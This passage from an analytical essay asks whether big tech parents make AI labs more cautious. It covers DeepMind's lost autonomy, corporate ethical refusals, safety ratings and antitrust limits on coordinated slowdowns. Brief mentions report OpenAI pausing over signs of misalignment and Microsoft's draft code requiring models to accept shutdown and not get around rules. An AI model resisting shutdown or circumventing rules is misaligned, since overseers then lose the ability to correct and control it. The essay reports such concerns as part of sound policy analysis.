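| Alphabet, July | Fell nearly 7% | Cloud up 82%, search up 17% | First quarter of negative free cash flow; warning of much higher capital expenditure in 2027 |
| Alphabet, October | Fell more than 11% | Cloud more than doubled; search up 12%, below expectations | $300 billion of capital expenditure expected in 2027 |
| Amazon, October | Fell 5% at first in after-hours trading | AWS up 39%; advertising up 12%, below expectations | Forecast for 2026 unchanged at about $220 billion |
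| Meta, October | Rose 5% | Advertising up 26% | Negative free cash flow; bottom of 2026 forecast raised |

Alphabet's shares fell in July despite strong growth, apparently because investors disliked its spending. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people were reacting to the "negative milestone" of negative cash flow. He thought they were overreacting, although he cut his own price target for the shares. Investors were also nervous that week about powerful new Chinese models, so spending may not account for all of the fall.

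Growth seems to have mattered more in October. Meta's shares rose even though it had negative free cash flow and was raising its spending forecast. Amazon only repeated its earlier spending forecast, but its shares fell after it reported weak advertising growth and a low profit forecast. Some of Amazon's weakness came from holding Prime Day in the second quarter instead of the third. Alphabet disappointed investors on both search and spending, and its shares fell the most of the four. Investors apparently tolerate very high spending much more readily when a company's older business is growing quickly.

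This matters for restraint because a slowdown would cut spending and growth together. A standard formula values a company at:

cash paid out next year / (r − g)

Here r is the annual return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect the payments to grow. Suppose a company can pay out $100 billion, investors require 8%, and they expect growth of 5%. The company is worth about $3.33 trillion. If it builds fewer data centres, it can pay out $120 billion. Its value then rises to $3.43 trillion if expected growth falls to 4.5%, but drops to $3 trillion if expected growth falls to 4%. The extra cash makes up for a loss of at most 0.6 percentage points of growth. Real companies' growth changes over time, but investors face roughly this trade-off when a board proposes to slow down.

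Investors have rewarded a spending cut before. In February 2023 Meta lowered its forecast for that year's capital expenditure from at least $34 billion to at most $33 billion, announced $40 billion of share buybacks and reported better revenue than analysts expected. Its shares rose 23% the next day. But Zuckerberg was promising to make Meta more efficient, which is different from promising to let a rival go first.

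Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5% on 5 August 2026, when it announced a new head for Google DeepMind and the departure of Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. It published no quarterly results that day, so investors were presumably worried about Google's place in AI. They would therefore probably dislike a slowdown if they thought Google was giving up its place at the front, though they might welcome one that Alphabet described as a smaller building programme with the same models.

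Page and Brin can withstand a fall of 11% without losing control, but Pichai and the other executives have a personal financial reason to avoid one. Alphabet's proxy statement lists only one financial measure for executive pay, shareholder return relative to other large US companies. In February 2026 Pichai received about 1.35 million shares, twice the target number, because Alphabet's three-year return had been so high. They were worth roughly $400 million at the average price in March.

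The board's compensation committee argues that long-term share awards discourage short-term risks. A three-year measure should make executives less afraid of a 90-day delay, if they expect the share price to recover. But it gives them no extra pay for preventing harm to other people.

### DeepMind's money and its bid for independence

DeepMind is the clearest test of whether a rich parent company can leave an AI lab free to be careful. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google agreed to their request for an ethics board but never published its members' names. The founders also said they had made it a condition of the sale that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

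Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered DeepMind's losses for years and waived £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind's accounts show losses of £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, and its losses for 2017 to 2019 came to about £1.25 billion. In 2020 it reported a profit of £44 million, but only after its revenue had roughly tripled to £826 million because other Alphabet companies paid it more for research. DeepMind's profit or loss therefore depended largely on how much Alphabet decided to pay it.

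DeepMind's founders wanted legal protection as well as money. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had spent years negotiating for a structure like a non-profit's, because they believed no single company should control very powerful AI. Google would have kept funding DeepMind. Hassabis told staff that spring that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

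Google's refusal to give up control of DeepMind was understandable. It had bought the lab, paid its losses and supplied its computers, and few owners would give up something that might soon be worth far more. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it had no other large customer. Its founders could threaten to leave with their best researchers, but they would have needed money and chips from elsewhere.

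After ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared their code red, and in April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research team. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the changes would speed up progress and help Google develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In his own note, which DeepMind published, Hassabis described the merged group as "a single, focused unit".

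Although the merger was partly a defeat for Hassabis, it put him in charge of nearly all of Google's most important AI work, including Gemini, so someone who had asked for independent oversight now had more influence over what Google built. He also had to produce models that Search, Cloud and Android could sell. According to Cai, a 2025 Reuters investigation found that he had opposed some projects that might have brought Alphabet revenue or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

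The condition about military use no longer seems to apply. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 that lets the military use its technology, and that several employees said publicly they had resigned over it. Google's main models come from the lab whose founders had asked for the condition. The founders could have refused to sell the lab without it in 2014, but they lost that leverage once they sold.

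### The change of August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over research, model development and the Gemini app as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu doesn't have Hassabis's former title of chief executive.

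Hassabis described the move as his own choice. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes him saying that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was "close at hand", and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and influence what came next. Pichai said that Hassabis would concentrate on scientific discovery and on shaping the future of the technology, and would stay close to Kavukcuoglu and the lab. If advanced AI was close, it makes some sense for someone who had thought about it for so long to stop managing product schedules.

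Cai's account is less favorable to Google. Drawing on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development, Cai describes the change as another step in the lab's long loss of autonomy. The day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several non-technical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. One of the people interviewed said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's support. Senior managers in the cloud division expected his appointment to ease their disputes with the lab over scarce AI chips.

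The timing also suggests commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro was about two months late, and Google was already under heavy pressure over the delay, which it hadn't wanted. Noam Shazeer, who had helped to build LaMDA and later returned to Google to co-lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. A head of the lab would have found it hard to argue for another two months for safety that summer, even though Alphabet could easily have afforded it.

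Both accounts can be partly right. Hassabis had handed most of the management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, so the change mostly made official what was already happening. Hassabis may have wanted to go as much as Brin wanted someone faster, and Kavukcuoglu may prove just as careful. But the person who runs the lab can tell the team to stop work on a model, whereas a chair with fewer management duties can only advise against releasing it. Hassabis gave up that everyday power when, by his own account, the most important decisions were close.

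Jeff Dean's departure, which Google said was unconnected, raises a further doubt about subsidised labs. After 27 years at Google, Dean left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. He meant freedom in research rather than slower research, and automating AI research could speed up the race. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing, so Dean has Google's money in a company Google doesn't run, which is close to what DeepMind's founders had asked for.

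## What the companies did when caution had a price

All four companies have turned down business on ethical grounds since 2018, mostly because it involved weapons or face recognition. These decisions show what rich companies will give up, though only in cases that became public.

| Decision | Income at stake | Did a rival threaten the core business? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: left Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-footage contract, and ruled out AI weapons | Up to $250 million a year | No | Dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
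| Google, 2018: held back general face recognition from cloud customers | Not published | No | No known reversal |
| Microsoft, 2019–2020: refused to sell face recognition to US police | Not published | No | Yes; extended in 2024 |
| Amazon, 2020: stopped police using its face recognition | Not published, probably small | No | Made indefinite in 2021 |
| Meta, 2021: shut down Facebook's face recognition | No direct sales | Yes, TikTok, but not through face recognition | Partly; some uses returned in 2024 |

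### Google and the Pentagon

In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

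Greene put the value of the contract at $9 million, but journalists published internal emails in which managers expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue, and no rival could have used Maven to take searches away from Google. The project continued after Google left, and Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had since picked up about $50 million of the work.

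In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. An extra billion dollars a year would have mattered to Google Cloud, which had revenue of less than $6 billion in 2018. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might well have lost anyway. In December 2022, it became one of four companies sharing the contract that replaced JEDI.

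Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer lists forbidden uses. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

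Alphabet's annual operating income roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2024, so Google dropped the pledge when it could most easily afford to keep it. Winning government customers for Google Cloud, by then a large business, is a likelier commercial reason than ChatGPT's threat to Search, because a Pentagon contract does little to protect Search. Google's managers may also have changed their minds about military work after Russia invaded Ukraine. Employees had less influence than in 2018, and in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

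An independent lab has since taken a bigger risk over military work. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors as well as its own Pentagon contract. Anthropic kept both limits, even though it had no search engine or office software business to fall back on. It does accept other military work, and outside reviewers have criticized it for that.

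### Face recognition

Google said in December 2018 that its cloud business wouldn't offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. It kept using the technology in Google Photos to group pictures of the same person, and later let approved media companies use a tool that recognises celebrities.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that the company had refused to put face recognition in a California police force's cars and body cameras. Microsoft had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men, so it would have made more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities, and officers would have stopped innocent people. In June 2020 Smith said Microsoft wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use. In 2024 Microsoft extended the ban to police use of OpenAI's models on Azure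 for face recognition. The pledge didn't rule out sales to other government customers, though. Emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union show that Microsoft had tried to interest the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in face recognition in 2017 and 2018.

Amazon waited longer. Police could use its image-analysis service, Rekognition, to compare a suspect's face with a database of mugshots. One of its first police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid between $6 and $12 a month. In January 2019 the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a test in which Rekognition got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong about 31% of the time. Amazon replied that guessing someone's gender isn't the same as identifying them, and went on selling Rekognition to police for more than a year.

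Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, on 10 June 2020. This was about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis and two days after IBM said it was leaving the facial recognition market. Amazon made the halt indefinite in 2021. It could have afforded the halt as easily in 2019, so public anger explains the timing better than profits do. The halt covers only face matching in criminal investigations, not the rest of the service. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition.

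Meta said in November 2021 that it would shut down the system that suggested names for people in Facebook photos and delete the face data of more than a billion users. It had never sold this technology directly, and keeping it had become expensive. Earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, where companies need consent to collect face data. Meta later paid Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. Closing the system may have been the more profitable choice if it saved Meta from more lawsuits, and in that case it wasn't restraint in the sense used here.

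Meta began using face recognition again in October 2024, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people get back into locked accounts. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to let its smart glasses identify people. Because Meta sells the glasses, refusing to offer this feature would cost it more than shutting down face recognition did in 2021.

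None of these companies gave up anything it would have struggled to replace, except perhaps Google with JEDI. Their conduct is consistent with Roe's theory that firms with rents can afford good deeds, but a company with ordinary profits could also have afforded most of what they did. Competition in AI hasn't ended such refusals. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS.

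### How the four compare with OpenAI and Anthropic

Google and Meta do worse than OpenAI and Anthropic in both of the safety ratings below, the opposite of what we would expect if having a rich parent company made an AI developer more cautious.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. Seven outside experts gave letter grades based on the companies' published documents and survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. The institute has campaigned for slower AI development. Each expert also decides how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades partly reflect the experts' own views of what matters.

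SaferAI, a French non-profit, used a narrower method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scoring the documents in which twelve companies say how they will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "may consider".

| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
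|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 18% |

All of these scores are low. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. They scored only what companies had written down, so a score can understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. Their score for Anthropic predates the February 2026 version of its policy, which weakened its promise to pause.

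Google's worst result is in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public gets to see. It scored 12%, the lowest of the six companies, against 49% for Anthropic and 25% for Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute advises Google to appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and says it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without top executives' agreement. Alphabet could pay for all this out of a few hours' profit, but it would have to give up some of its managers' power, which it refused to do when DeepMind asked for independence.

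Neither rating measures spending. Google might spend more on safety than Anthropic and still get a lower grade, but nobody outside the companies can check what they spend.

### Frameworks, late reports and outside testing

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon waited until February 2025, the deadline companies had agreed to at a summit in Seoul the year before. Differences in the companies' finances can't explain this order, because writing a framework costs very little.

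Google and OpenAI have similar records of publishing safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Sixty British politicians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. That February, OpenAI had also taken about three weeks to publish a safety report on its Deep Research agent. In April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card that summer, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it had promised in its draft framework to share test results.

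The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a wider range of outside testers. About a month after releasing Gemini 2.5, Google published a fuller report that mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to their offices and systems, much like the access employees have. This could slow the companies down if an evaluator found something serious.

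*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing, testing and users. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one. Meta's score fell by 29 points from the year before, OpenAI's by 14 and the other three companies' by 6 or less, though changes to the questions may explain some of the decline. IBM scored 95 out of 100, far above all five. IBM and the other two companies near the top sell mainly to businesses, which fits the earlier finding that firms do more of whatever their customers can check and will pay for.

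### What six companies can prove

These six companies are enough to show that a company without an older business can rate better than rivals that have one, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. They also show that large profits don't guarantee a good rating, since Meta has large profits and rated poorly.

These ratings can't show that rich parents make labs less careful. If wealth had no effect and SaferAI's ranking of these six were random, the two independent labs would still have a one in fifteen chance of taking the top two places. The result also depends on which companies we compare. In the AI Safety Index, the three labs whose owners clearly have a large older business (Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba) average 1.40. The other six average slightly lower, at 1.21, because xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got very low grades. But xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. If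 we count SpaceX as a rich parent, the order reverses, with labs that have rich parents averaging 1.21 and the others 1.32.

We also can't tell from the ratings how Google DeepMind would have behaved without Google. Its founders cared about safety before they sold the company, and on its own it might have become another Anthropic or run out of money.

The founders' aims probably explain the ranking better than profits do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company with a reputation for safety, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. Meta came to AI from advertising. But aims can't fully explain the ranking, because Musk has warned about AI for years and his company has some of the weakest safety practices in the index.

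Staff can also influence how cautious a company is. Engineers who object to a project can resign, as some did over Maven, and companies compete hard to hire AI researchers. A lab has more to lose by breaking its safety promises if people joined because of them. Google's employees seem to have had this kind of influence in 2018 and much less by 2024.

Regulation explains some of the rest. A California law now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must give theirs to its AI Office, so the ratings partly reflect compliance. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Alphabet earns that much in operating income about every three minutes. Meta paid far more, over $2 billion in Illinois and Texas, and those payments probably did more to change its use of face recognition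 than financial slack did.

### What the companies said about slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, a few days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were more divided.

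Google's support came from Hassabis, who called Amodei's direction "correct for meeting this critical moment" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*), but by then he no longer ran Google DeepMind. Nadella said Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of evaluators inside the labs. But he didn't want a handful of companies to control the process, and asked for a role for other countries, industries and universities.

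Amazon called for safeguards and "rigorous testing", according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Calls for AI Safeguards Without a Slowdown. Can AWS Benefit?* describes Amazon's position as safeguards without a slowdown. That position would suit a company that sells computing to the labs.

Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown, arguing that every lab already has the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. This is the franchise value argument, which is weak where the harm would be catastrophic. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said later in the month that demand for AI also pushes companies to make it safe.

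ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg saying that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. If the account is right, the company with perhaps the most to fear from a rival's assistant was willing to let rivals sell theirs first. That counts against the view that a threat to the core business always makes a company hurry. But Muse shops with its users' money, and a security failure in its first month could have ruined the product, so a company thinking only of profit might have waited just as long.

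### Who has paid for caution in 2026?

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, a trade magazine, the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Such a model would sometimes disappoint customers, so the code could cost Microsoft money. It hasn't yet, because Microsoft wasn't using the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, while most of the company's AI revenue depends on OpenAI.

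Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the White House that they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that they set January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards. Microsoft and Amazon weren't among the six. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors are cheap for companies of this size, and would become expensive only if they found a problem and the company delayed a model because of it.

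According to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), Andy Jassy told officials in June that researchers had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to get information for cyberattacks, and the government then ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and its Mythos model. Amazon stood to lose money too, because it sells Anthropic's models and owns a large stake in the company. But most of the cost fell on Anthropic, and Amazon didn't have to withdraw a model of its own.

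The clearest delays at the frontier in 2026 came from the independent labs. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and that OpenAI was pausing some development while it studied signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers hadn't intended. Siegler adds that the labs may have had less flattering reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's pause was probably short, since its GPT-6 Astra model was setting records on a mathematics test in September.

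Siegler also notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. A company whose core business let it wait would do much the same. But both companies were well behind the leaders and had invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. They were paying other companies to stay at the frontier, so their patience didn't slow frontier development.

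### Why executives wait for each other

Most executives who want a slowdown want their rivals to slow down too, and the delay condition explains why. In the earlier example, a search company that waits alone raises its chance of losing the market by 10 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by at least 5.6 points. If its rivals wait as well, its chance of losing the market might rise by only 1 point, and a 0.56-point reduction in accident risk would be enough. Waiting together also benefits the public more, because no careless rival launches in the meantime.

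Even a company with thin margins can therefore afford joint restraint, but every company can also use it as an excuse not to act alone. An executive who promises to slow down if everyone else does won't have to as long as one rival refuses, and Zuckerberg has refused. A company in the lead might also like an agreement that stops others from catching up.

The same condition now appears in some of the companies' own safety policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risks against its competitors', standards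 could fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind. Google and Meta weakened their promises even though they had far more money than OpenAI and Anthropic to keep them alone.

American competition law makes a joint promise risky. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

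The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay isn't necessarily one. Companies may legally copy each other as long as each decides for itself. But judges looking for signs of a secret agreement consider, among other things, whether a company did something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same. A costly delay fits that description. If the companies did slow down together, the executives' stated reason for wanting to, that slowing down alone would hurt them, could become evidence against them.

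Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to hold back together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies might have a better case for sharing test results or agreeing on a safety standard, because courts usually judge such agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models would be much harder to defend.

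The companies have two safer choices. Each can delay by itself, as Zuckerberg says Meta did with Muse, because competition law doesn't require anyone to launch a product. Or they can ask the government to make everyone wait, since the law protects lobbying even when competitors do it together. Hassabis's proposal falls between the two. He wants an industry-funded standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. That supervision gives the authority's members much of their legal protection. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but wanted regulators to explain what was allowed.

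Until regulators act, the lawsuit raises the cost of companies' least expensive form of restraint. A company that wants to slow down without a new law has to do it alone, and profits from an older business would help most in that case. None of the four has yet announced that it will use those profits to hold back a leading general-purpose model while its rivals go ahead.
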